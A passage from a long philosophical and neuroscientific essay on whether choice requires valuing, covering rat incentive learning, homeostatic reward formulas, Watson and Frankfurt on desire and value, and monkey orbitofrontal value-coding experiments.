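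After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been short of sodium before, so they had never had a chance to learn that strong salt could taste good. The next day, the salt lever came out again, this time without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

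The experimenters gave the rats the strong salt solution only later that day, and the rats reacted as if they liked it. After their sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the solution since the day of the test.

Past reward cannot explain this, because every earlier experience with the salt had been bad. The rats must have remembered that the lever signaled a salty taste, not just something unpleasant. Their lack of sodium then made that taste attractive. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made the rats more likely to find another lever attractive, but this would not explain why they kept ignoring the third lever.

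In one model of the effect, a cue's pull is its learned value plus log κ, where κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and a new need raises log κ to 5, the pull becomes 3, and the animal approaches a cue it used to avoid. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the model describes this change without explaining how the brain produces it.

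### How both results can hold

The rats at the food lever had to taste the food before their new state affected their behavior, but the rats at the salt lever did not. The simplest explanation is that different systems controlled the two behaviors. A rat presses a food lever because pressing brings food. Nibbling the salt lever had never brought anything. It was a Pavlovian response, of the kind rats make to signs of something good to eat.

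On this view, a Pavlovian system can combine the memory of a taste with the body's current state to produce approach or avoidance immediately. The goal-directed system relies on a stored record of how good the result has been, which needs to be updated. This view also fits the experiments with two actions in a row, since food cues are more likely to directly influence the action closest to the food.

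Brain studies support the same conclusion. Dayan and Berridge report that drugs that block dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, make cues less motivating but leave incentive learning intact. Rats can still adjust to a sudden need for salt after surgeons have removed their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that includes the orbitofrontal cortex.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggested a rival explanation, in which the goal-directed system does estimate the food's new value, but with high uncertainty because the state is new. The habit system's estimate doesn't reflect the change, so its uncertainty stays low. If the system with less uncertainty controls behavior, the rat keeps pressing as before until tasting the food removes the uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge add that Pavlovian predictions might be less uncertain, since they don't have to include whether an action will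 work. They consider the question open.

The two explanations differ on what the rat knows before it tastes the food, but under both, a bodily need can change how much something is worth to the animal. This is a serious problem for step 3 if "value" means the worth of an option. A defender of step 3 can still say that no rat judged salt to be good, and these experiments give no evidence that any did.

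### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

If needs give things value, it should be possible to say how much. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula. They start from the set points of the body, such as its normal temperature or level of blood sugar, and define drive as a measure of how far the body is from all of them together:

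D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + … + |sₖ − hₖ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here each *h* is the current level of one bodily quantity and each *s* is its set point. The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from eating, drinking or anything else is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = D before − D after

With a single need, drive is the deficit raised to the power *n*/*m*. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, drive is the square of the deficit. Suppose an animal eats two units of food, each of which reduces its deficit by 1.

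| Deficit before | Drive before | Deficit after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 (a surplus of 1) | 1 | 0 |

The same two units of food give a reward of 20 to a very hungry animal, 8 to a moderately hungry one and 0 to one that is nearly full. The nearly full animal would do better to eat one unit, which would bring it exactly to its set point and give a reward of 1. An animal with no deficit would get a reward of −4 from two units, so overeating is a punishment.

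The formula also implies caution about risk. At a deficit of 6, two units of food are worth 20 and four units are worth 32. A gamble with an equal chance of four units or none is therefore worth 16 on average, less than the 20 for a certain two units.

Needs can also interfere with each other. If the animal with a hunger deficit of 3, for which the food was worth 8, also has a thirst deficit of 6, its drive is the square root of 3⁴ + 6⁴, or about 37.1. Eating lowers it to about 36.0, so the food is worth only about 1.1. This matches a common finding that one strong need reduces the appeal of whatever would satisfy another. The calculation also puts food and water on a common scale, which Spurrett thinks an efficient chooser needs.

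Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that seeks as much of this reward as possible will keep its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. For example, an animal that lets its deficit grow from 0 to 6 and then eats its way back loses 36 in reward and then gains 36. If early and late rewards count equally, the total is 0, the same as if it had never gone hungry. If the later gain counts for 90 per cent as much, the total is −3.6, and the animal does better by staying fed.

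One experiment seems to contradict the formula. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, although both would have relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin reply that animals estimate how much a drink will help from its taste and feel, and that water through a tube provides neither. Similarly, they argue that saccharin appeals to animals because it tastes like sugar, which leads them to overestimate how much it will help. On this account, the reward depends on the expected reduction in drive, not the actual one.

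Other researchers have built on the idea. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a drive function of this kind to model how the taste of salt and the need for it interact. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to artificial agents with simulated bodily needs.

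The model's formula gives the value of food in a given state but doesn't explain how an animal learns that value. To explain incentive learning, the formula has to be combined with some account of learning, because an animal that could calculate the new value as soon as its hunger changed would not need to taste the food first. The formula also underestimates how appealing food is. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, animals find most foods attractive even when they are close to their ideal state. People often eat dessert after a large dinner, for example.

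More importantly, the formula leaves out everything that has no obvious set point. It gives the soup a high value for the fasting woman but doesn't account for the value of her protest. Adding a set point for justice would let the formula treat her protest as reducing a deficit, but with enough invented set points it would fit any choice and so couldn't explain why she made this one.

### Rewards with no bodily need behind them

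Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews where rewards might come from. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A hungry person who opens the fridge to get some chocolate might give the chocolate a value of 10 and the open fridge a value of 0. The open fridge is only a means to an end, the chocolate. Rigoli asks how something that starts with a value of 0 can become an end.

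People seem to be born with some ends beyond food and safety. In every culture studied, very young children look for company and try to cooperate with adults. They are also curious about new things, even when they gain nothing else by exploring. So evolution can make something rewarding without connecting it to hunger, thirst or any other simple bodily deficit.

Other ends come from association. If a light regularly comes on before food arrives, a rat will learn to press a lever that only turns on the light. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. This behavior alone does not show that the rat values the light itself, since the rat may be pressing in the hope of food.

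To separate these possibilities, John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue predicted sugar solution. They then made the solution unattractive by pairing it with illness. When they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, the rats still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become rewarding in its own right, since the rats no longer had a reason to want what it predicted.

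This conclusion may be premature. Dayan and Berridge suggest that, after long training, an animal may remember only roughly what a cue predicts, as "something tasty" rather than as this particular solution. A rat with such a vague memory might keep responding to the cue after the solution had become disgusting. It would still be treating the cue as a means to food, without remembering which food.

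Longer chains of association make Rigoli's view more plausible. In a study by Rescorla, animals learned that a light predicted food, and then, with no food present, that a tone predicted the light. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, so the cue further from the food depended less on it. Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food had lost its value. If they did, that would be better evidence that the tone had become an end in itself.

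A signal can also gain value through its association with relief. If one signal comes before an electric shock and another means that no shock is coming, the safety signal may itself become rewarding. In people, money and praise could start as signs of other good things and later be valued for their own sake. Sotala hypothesizes that guiding values form through a similar process.

People can also learn from each other to find things rewarding. Someone who sees another person enjoy something may come to associate it with that enjoyment. Rigoli also describes "imitative incentive learning", in which a person adopts the ends that someone else pursues. If a boy starts collecting stamps because his sister does, and comes to care about the stamps themselves, he has acquired a new end. If he copies the way she opens a jar of sweets, he has only learned a means to something he already wanted. Rigoli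 suggests that the ability to adopt other people's ends evolved because it lets people learn more from each other and makes it easier for them to cooperate.

The fasting woman may have come to care about prisoners in a similar way, perhaps because her parents did. Rangel and colleagues consider it an open question how moral concerns enter into decisions. The brain might use the same systems that value food, treating it as rewarding to keep a moral rule and unpleasant to break one. Or it might handle moral concerns with separate systems that nobody has found yet.

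Association and imitation could explain why the woman's protest matters to her, but they do not easily explain why an argument could end it. In Parkinson's experiment, rats kept working for the cue after the sugar had lost its appeal. The woman, by contrast, would stop fasting if her friend won the argument about the law, even if she had found the protest rewarding until then.

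## Wanting something and valuing it

Campolo's distinction between drives and values allows people to act on either, so the fasting woman could eat the soup just because she was hungry. A defender of step 2 could make the stronger claim that people never act without judging something to be good. If that is true, an agent that made no such judgements could not act as people do, however strong its drives were. Philosophers have tested this stronger claim mainly on imagined people, including a mother, some addicts and a man who turns on radios.

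### Hume's view of reason and Plato's

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) compares two views of what reason contributes to action. On David Hume's view, people use reason to find out what is true and how to get what they want, but their wants don't come from reason. On Plato's view, the reasoning part of the mind is also a source of motivation, because judging something to be good involves wanting it.

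Watson explains the contrast with a simple model of decision-making. A person gives each possible outcome a value, estimates how likely each action is to bring it about, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the fasting woman gives the repeal of the prison law a value of 10 and the bowl of soup a value of 3. She thinks repeal has a 60 per cent chance if she keeps fasting and a 20 per cent chance if she stops. Fasting is worth 6, and eating is worth 5 (3 for the soup and 2 for the remaining chance of repeal), so she fasts. If her friend convinces her that fasting raises the chance only to 40 per cent, fasting is worth 4, so she eats.

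Hume could accept all of this, because reasoning has changed only the probabilities. On Plato's view, but not on Hume's, the woman could also use reasoning to work out whether repeal deserves a 10.

The woman's fast therefore gives Plato less support than it may seem. If she stops because she learns that the law protects prisoners, she may still want better treatment for them. She has only learned that her fast would not help. A better example for Plato would be someone who started or stopped caring about prisoners because of an argument about what matters. Campolo's philosopher, who revised her ethical beliefs, might be such a person, though a follower of Hume could say that she wanted to do the right thing all along.

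Watson's own case for Plato starts with people who act intentionally but don't seem to act freely, such as kleptomaniacs, and doesn't depend on changes of mind. A kleptomaniac who steals a scarf gets what he wants, so it is hard to say what he is unable to do. Watson answers that "what he most wants" has two meanings. It can mean the object of his strongest desire, which is the scarf, or what he values most, which may be an honest life. His own desire to steal keeps him from what he values. This answer works only if people can desire things without valuing them.

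### Desires without value

Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Watson thinks neither of them values the act even slightly, so it isn't a case of the costs outweighing some small value.

These urges pass quickly, but Watson thinks people can have the same attitude to a lasting desire. He imagines a man who believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and compares him with someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life. The celibate sees some good in sex but more in celibacy, so he thinks he is giving something up, while the other man thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. The two might behave identically, so a record of their choices would not reveal the difference.

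Watson agrees that even the second man has a reason to satisfy his desires, since leaving them unsatisfied is unpleasant. But he notes that this is only a reason to get rid of the desires, which a tranquilliser or a cold shower would also do. He also accepts that people can almost always find something good about what they desire. The man may have to admit that sex would be pleasant. But Watson's main claim doesn't depend on cases where someone sees nothing good in what they desire. It holds as long as people sometimes desire something else more strongly than what they value most.

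Valuing differs from mere desire in why people want something, not in what they want. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she thinks she needs the nourishment, or because she enjoys eating. Watson holds that appetites such as hunger, and emotions such as anger and fear, produce desires that can arise and persist regardless of what the person judges to be good. People can sometimes cultivate an appetite or try to get rid of one, but an appetite they chose to cultivate can persist after they stop approving of it. Watson compares this to jumping from an airplane, presumably because a person can choose to jump but cannot then choose to stop falling.

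This supports the part of step 3 that says values do not alter drives, at least in the short run. But Watson concedes that drives affect what people value. People value eating partly because they get hungry. Many would feel they had lost something if a treatment ended their hunger for good and they lived on tasteless capsules that kept them healthy. Someone who had never had an appetite could not fully understand what other people see in a good dinner.

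Watson's point, unlike the experiments on rats, is about judgement. The fasting woman may sincerely judge that good meals are among the best things in life. This judgement would make little sense if she never got hungry, because it is partly about her hunger.

Watson does not count everything that opposes an appetite as a value either. A man who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still call it wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it, even though he now sees no good reason to stay married. Watson thinks this aversion is as independent of the man's judgement as hunger is. So if the fasting woman simply absorbed her concern for prisoners from her parents, as Rigoli's account of imitation would allow, it would be a value in Watson's sense only if she also endorsed it.

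Watson defines a person's values as the principles and aims that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a worked-out plan for such a life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. Values must also have some influence on what a person does. Someone who claims to value honesty but is never even slightly inclined to be honest probably doesn't value it.

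### Frankfurt's wanton

A few years before Watson, Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explained the same inner conflicts using desires about desires, without separating valuing from desiring.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave the drug. The doctor wants the craving but does not want to act on it. More often, people want one of the desires they already have to determine what they do. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a "second-order volition". For example, someone may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work.

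A "wanton" has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, and doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt thinks that all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons, as are very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may still be good at working out how to get what it wants, and may put off satisfying one desire because of another.

Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who have the same physical addiction and always end up taking the drug. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have some desire to refrain, perhaps because of conditioning, but he does not care which desire wins. He may plan carefully to get the drug if it is hard to find.

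If Frankfurt's description of the wanton makes sense, an agent can choose, plan and solve problems without any view about which of its desires should move it to act. The addicts also make the same choice each time, so they differ only in how they make it.

Second-order volitions differ from Watson's values. Frankfurt says they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A person can form them carelessly and for any reason or none. Watson's values are judgements about what is worth doing, usually not about the person's own desires. When the fasting woman decided to fast, she probably thought about prisons, not about whether she wanted her political desires to override her hunger. People can also come to value a course of action they had not desired before thinking about it.

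Watson accepts that values and second-order volitions usually go together. Someone who judges that she ought to fast will normally also want her desire to fast to determine what she does. But he thinks she has this volition because of her judgement, so the judgement is more basic.

### What makes a desire one's own

Frankfurt uses second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should move one to act, to explain how a desire can be a person's own in a special sense. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will.

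The obvious objection is that a second-order volition is just another desire. Watson asks why it should count as the addict's own view when the craving does not. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton at that level. A third-order desire to settle the matter would raise the same question, as would every higher-order desire after it. Holton, in *Free Will XII*, adds that a hypnotist might implant a second-order desire in someone. If that person then brought his other desires into line with it, he would hardly be exercising free will.

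Frankfurt had seen the threat of a regress. He replied that a person can commit himself so decisively to a desire that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to keep asking. He adds that if commitment is what matters, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action, and orders of desire would not be needed to explain anything.

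In later work, Frankfurt tried to explain what such a commitment involves. According to Holton, he compared it to checking a sum. A person who gets the same answer several times may decide it is right because he expects further checks to agree. Holton thinks the comparison works less well for someone with conflicting desires, who has to take a side and is not predicting that the conflict will go away. Frankfurt also suggested that a higher-order desire can settle the matter if the person is satisfied with it, meaning he has no still higher desire to be rid of it. But a desire might go unopposed just because the person has never thought about it.

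In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith consider a more promising reply from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman holds that a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. The fasting woman might have a policy of giving weight to her concern for prisoners whenever she votes, gives money or plans her week. Such a policy organises her life over time, unlike a passing second-order desire.

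Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether she could have this policy while believing that her concern gives her no reason to do anything. If she could, it is hard to see why the policy would make the concern her own. If she could not, having the policy seems to involve judging that the concern gives her a reason to act, which is close to Watson's original view.

Watson's view has problems too. A hypnotist who can implant a second-order desire could presumably implant a judgement. Holton also notes that Watson later accepted that people can freely do something for fun or thrills even when they don't think it best. Someone who stays too long at a party, for example, acts much more freely than a kleptomaniac does.

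Sayre-McCord and Smith also point out that people cannot always disown what they disapprove of. An alcoholic may sincerely wish her desire to drink did not move her, but that desire may still be a central part of who she is. They suggest a belief or desire is someone's own, in one important sense, if it is stable. They imagine a mother who will go on believing her son is a responsible supermarket employee whatever the evidence, but who changes her opinion about which football team is strongest as the results change. Her belief about her son is more characteristic of her, even though it is less rational.

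This bears on step 5, the claim that artificial systems have no values of their own. If "own" only means stable and characteristic, any system with a lasting aim might have values of its own, wherever the aim came from. Fewer systems will have them if "own" means that the system judges the aim to be worth pursuing. Sayre-McCord and Smith themselves think stability is not enough for autonomy, and they agree with Watson that autonomy requires such a judgement.

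### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He does not do this to hear music, news, or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the man's actions are not reflexes. He will enter a room because he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives.

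Quinn used the radio man to criticise a common theory of desire, on which a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. The radio man has such a state, and Quinn argued that it may help to explain why he turns on a radio but gives him no reason to do it. To have a reason, he would need to think that turning on radios led to something good or away from something bad. Quinn concluded that a push towards an action can't by itself justify the action, even from the agent's own point of view.

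Smithies and Weiss agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios. They argue that someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has one. They mean a reason that bears on whether the act is rational given what he knows, not on whether it will turn out well. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing in favour of turning on radios. He doesn't enjoy it or feel like doing it, and he would have to learn about his disposition by watching what he does.

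Unlike Quinn, they think what is missing is a feeling of attraction rather than a judgement. If the man felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it, even if he saw no value in it. They distinguish this feeling from compulsion, since someone may have an irresistible urge to vomit without finding vomiting at all attractive.

One argument for their view is that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it cannot think about value. Another uses a version of Mark Twain's story in which Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's sympathy gives him a good reason to help Jim, even though it conflicts with his judgement. A third is that if the radio man formed a completely irrational belief that turning on radios was valuable, the belief would not give him a reason to turn them on.

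According to Smithies and Weiss, enjoyment isn't what is missing either. People can feel attracted to retirement and then find it boring. Before they retire, they can know by reflection that it attracts them, but not that they will enjoy it.

Quinn's example of the radio man does not establish that desiring something involves judging it to be good. Quinn was unsure whether the man's state counted as a desire, and claimed only that it gave him no reason to act. To conclude that it is not a desire, Smithies and Weiss have to add that every basic desire, meaning one not held for any further reason, gives its owner some reason to act. Someone who rejects this can say that the man does want to turn on radios, though this is a very odd thing to want. Even if Smithies and Weiss are right, their conclusion is that desires dispose people to have certain feelings, which doesn't imply that people with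 desires must make judgements about value.

The example also counts against the idea that all action requires valuing. The man acts intentionally and adjusts what he does to his beliefs, but he sees nothing good in it. Smithies and Weiss accept that a creature with no feelings of attraction or aversion could have states that motivated it exactly as human feelings motivate people. They think it would lack the reasons that those feelings provide.

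### Wanting only what seems good

On an old view, people want only what they see as good. Philosophers often call this desiring things "under the guise of the good". The view is attractive partly because it explains why desires usually make actions intelligible. A woman who crosses the road because a cake in a shop window looks delicious makes sense to herself in a way that the radio man does not.

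In *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins distinguishes the claim that desires present their objects as good from the claim that people always act in pursuit of something that seems good. Hawkins defends only a version of the first claim, and is agnostic about whims and about appetites such as thirst. So even if Hawkins is right, people may sometimes act on motives that involve no evaluation.

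The simplest version of the view is that wanting something means believing it is good. Weakness of will is an obvious problem for this view, because people often want what they think they should not have. Many of these cases are easy to explain. A woman who eats a third slice of cake against her better judgement can believe that the cake is good in one respect, its taste, and that eating it is a bad idea overall.

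This reply does not work as well for the mother in Watson's example. A defender could say that she believes relief from the crying would be good. Hawkins objects that this changes what she wants, since she is tempted to drown the child, not just to get relief. It also doesn't help to say that she believes drowning the child would be both good overall and bad overall. She would then be contradicting herself, when she is only tempted to do something she knows is wrong.

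A person is sometimes attracted to an act because of what he thinks is bad about it. A boy might break a neighbour's window because it is wrong, and would not bother if the house were due for demolition. Many such boys may see something good in the excitement or in defying adults. But if a boy wants to do wrong and not just to feel excited, this explanation replaces what he wants with something else, as it did with the mother.

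Other desires seem too trivial to involve a belief about value. Hawkins borrows an example from a children's book about a young badger called Frances, who likes to make her lunch "come out even". If her sandwich takes twelve bites, she eats her pickle and chocolate bar in twelve bites each and drinks her milk in twelve sips, alternating between them so that she finishes everything together. Frances enjoys this but could give no reason for thinking it has any worth. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that people do many things in this spirit, and that it is a mistake to describe all of these as the pursuit of value.

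A better version of the view compares desire with perception. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, drowning the baby might seem good to the mother for a moment, although she never believes it is. Breaking the window might seem good to the boy because it is wrong, even though he believes its wrongness counts against it. On this version, Frances's ritual can also appeal to her without making her believe it matters.

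Small children are a further problem for the view that wanting something involves seeing it as good. Frances's younger sister, Gloria, can barely talk but wants many things. If something can seem good only to someone who has the concept "good", and Gloria doesn't have it yet, then she wants things without their seeming good to her. Velleman suggests that adults teach children what "good" means partly by training desires the children already have, which would mean that those desires come before the concept.

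Hawkins tries to answer this objection by proposing that desire has a simpler kind of evaluative content than belief does, one that does not require mastering the concept. This might cover Gloria, who can at least focus on an object and want it, but not newborn babies. Hawkins thinks newborns have drives and reflexes but no desires in the relevant sense, because they cannot yet pick out objects to want.

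Defenders of the original argument face a problem whichever way they define "seeing something as good." If it means judging the thing to be good, people can want things without seeing them as good, as the mother and Gloria do. If it only means finding the thing attractive, the view is much more plausible, but a hungry rat may then see food as good too, which would contradict step 3.

### Valuing as wanting to want

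The converse of Plato's view, which people might also doubt, is that no one can judge something good without wanting it. This could be true even if people can want things without judging them good. Michael Smith defends a qualified form of it in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). People deliberate about what is worth doing in order to decide what to do. If someone could conclude that an action was worthwhile and then think "so what?", it is hard to see what further thought could get her to act. A separate desire to do worthwhile things would help only if deliberation were somehow connected to it.

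People can judge an action worthwhile without being motivated to do it. Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker's observation that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see all the good they could do and have no desire to do it. Brain damage can also leave patients with little motivation to start anything for themselves. Smith therefore concludes only that people who judge an action worthwhile will be motivated to do it unless they are irrational in some way. Stocker doubts that despair and apathy are always irrational.

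David Lewis connected valuing with motivation differently, by treating valuing as a kind of desire. As Pigden explains in *Desiring to Desire*, Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it. In his part of the symposium, later reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if people would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it.

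Lewis's account fits Stocker's examples well. A woman who is too depressed to care about her garden may still wish she did, in which case she values the garden although she has lost her desire to look after it. The man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil has those desires but wishes he did not.

The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked an account of this kind in 1903, the claim that "good" means "what we desire to desire". Pigden traces this claim to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to a private society in Cambridge in 1897. Moore pointed out that a person can understand the words and still ask whether what we desire to desire is good. If the two expressions meant the same, he argued, the question would be as silly as asking whether good things are good.

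Moore thought this also showed that goodness is a different property from being something we desire to desire. Pigden notes that many philosophers later rejected this step, because expressions with different meanings can stand for the same property, just as "water" and "H₂O" stand for the same substance. Philosophers also questioned whether synonyms must be obvious to everyone who understands them, since if they must be, no correct definition could teach anyone anything. Pigden still thinks a revised form of Moore's argument causes serious problems for Lewis.

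However, Moore's question is about what makes things good, and the argument about human choice needs only an account of what people do when they value something. Lewis could be right that valuing is wanting to want even if he is wrong about goodness. But Frankfurt's doctor wants to crave a drug, and it would be strange to conclude that he values taking it. Holton mentions a similar example from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, in which a person wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. A defender of Lewis could reply that valuing something requires wanting the desire for its own sake rather than for some further benefit. This would exclude both cases, though someone who wanted a craving out of pure curiosity might still be a counterexample.

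If Lewis is broadly right, valuing requires only that some of an agent's desires be about its other desires, and not, as Watson thinks, a source of motivation separate from desire. *The Primacy of the Passions* offers a related view, in which value is the order that reflection imposes on desires. On this view, people usually desire particular things because they find them valuable, but ultimately things are valuable because people, at their best, desire them. On either account, the line between drives and values is less sharp than step 3 suggests, because an agent could begin with only drives and come to value things by forming attitudes toward those drives.

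### What valuing adds to action

People can act without valuing what they do. The wanton addict plans how to get his drug, Gloria reaches for her sister's chocolate, and an adult may act on a whim she would not defend. Each of them has a motive and some idea of how to act on it. But an agent that never valued anything would lack several parts of ordinary human choice.

A wanton could not be in conflict with itself in the way that the unwilling addict is. Its desires can conflict, as hunger and thirst do when an animal has time to reach only food or water before dark, and it may be partly dissatisfied whichever desire it acts on. But because it has no preference about which desire prevails, it cannot lose in the way the addict does when he acts on a desire he wants to fail.

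A wanton also could not regret acting on a desire that it thinks should not have moved it. Watson describes desires that change a person's judgement only while she feels them. During that time she is inclined to say that the object of the desire is worth pursuing, but she does not think so before or afterwards. When she is calmer, she may regret having been influenced and try to prevent it from happening again. If the fasting woman ate the soup after persuading herself that one meal would make no difference, she might ask her friend not to bring any more. A wanton might be sorry that the soup had made it ill, but it would not object to having been moved by hunger.

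Finally, valuing allows people to revise their aims based on what they think is worth pursuing. A wanton can reason about how to get what it wants, and its desires can change with experience, as a rat's do when it finds that a food now tastes disgusting. But it does not ask whether it ought to want those things. The fasting woman can ask this about her concern for prisoners, and can even question her belief that protest is a good way to help them. She cannot question all her values at once, however, because, as Watson points out, a person can reject some values only by relying on others.

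According to step 1 of the argument, human-like choice changes after reflection. If this includes changes in what people think is worth pursuing, then an agent needs to value things to choose by the same process as people. This partly supports step 2, but only for choices of this kind. Frances can eat her sandwich in twelve bites without judging anything to be good, and people make many choices in much the same way.

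## Whether people choose by computing values

Step 2 of the argument is that choosing as people do requires assigning value to the options. People make many choices without judging anything to be good, but assigning value could involve less than judging. When someone picks a seat on a train, her brain might assign a value to each free seat and select the one with the highest value, even if she never thinks about what makes a seat good. Neuroscientists have been looking for evidence of this process since about 2000 and still disagree about how often it happens.

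### A single scale for unlike options

An apple and an orange differ in taste, texture, price and how messy they are to eat. According to the common-scale hypothesis, someone choosing between them combines everything that matters about the apple into one number, does the same for the orange, and takes the fruit with the higher number. She doesn't have to be aware of doing this. The idea is attractive mainly because apples and oranges otherwise have no natural basis for comparison, as Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) explains.

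Economists have long described choices with numbers of this kind, a practice many date to a 1738 paper by Daniel Bernoulli. They do not usually claim that the numbers exist in anyone's head. The economist Milton Friedman compared people to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the angles but may know no geometry. Many neuroscientists make the stronger claim that the brain does the calculation. *Neurobiology of Economic Choice* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2011) proposes a model in which people choose between goods, and not directly between the movements that would get them.

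The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv doubt that people make most of their choices by computing values (*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, 2021). They say the hypothesis requires the worth of an option to be a single number on a scale that covers any kind of good, including food, water and free time. That worth also has to belong to the option itself, so an apple should be worth the same whether the alternative is an orange or a pear.

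### Cells that track the worth of a drink

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, looked for such numbers in monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw offers of two different drinks, one on each side, in amounts that varied between trials. It chose a drink by moving its eyes to that side, and then received it.

In one session, the monkey chose between water and Kool-Aid. It liked one better but would take the other if there was enough of it. It had no clear preference when offered about four times as much of the drink it liked less. Fitting a curve to all its choices gave a ratio of 4.1.

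This ratio puts both drinks on one scale. If a unit of the less preferred drink is worth 1, a unit of the preferred drink is worth 4.1. The monkey should choose one unit of the preferred drink over three units of the other (4.1 against 3), but not over six (4.1 against 6). If the experimenters double the preferred drink to two units, the monkey should choose it even over six units of the other (8.2 against 6).

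Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, which Baltz and colleagues suppressed in their mice, and found three main types of response. Some cells tracked the worth of one of the drinks on offer. Others tracked only which drink the monkey chose. A third group, the "chosen value" cells, tracked the worth of the chosen drink. A chosen value cell should be about equally active when the monkey takes one unit of the preferred drink and when it takes four of the other, although the taste and amount differ. In one cell, value accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in firing.

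The cells' responses did not depend on which side a drink was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) adds that these three quantities explained the activity of the cells as a group better than many others, such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between their values.

Later experiments extended the result beyond flavours and amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe cells whose activity reflected how long a monkey had to wait for its juice or how much effort the juice required. In another study, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at sexual images of females, and the cells' activity reflected the combined value of the juice and the picture. Juice and a picture are much less alike than water and Kool-Aid, though still much more alike than soup and a protest.

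### Changing choices with an electric current

These recordings could not show that the monkeys used the values to choose. Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari (2020, *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*) that value signals can also guide learning, emotion, attention and movement. To find out whether the signals affected choices, he and his colleagues used electrodes to change the cells' activity.

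In one experiment, a monkey considered two drinks while a weak current made the cells for both fire faster. The current shifted the monkey's choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. It should have made both drinks more appealing, but not equally, because these cells adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose that grape juice comes in amounts worth between 0 and 10, that apple juice comes in amounts worth between 0 and 5, and that the cells for each juice cover its range with 0 to 20 impulses a second. Two extra impulses a second then add 1 to the apparent worth of the grape juice but only 0.5 to that of the apple juice, so the current should favour the grape juice.

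In the other experiment, a monkey saw the two offers one after the other. A stronger current during one offer made the monkey more likely to choose the other, presumably because the current disrupted its valuation of the offer it was viewing. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes a follow-up in which weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either.

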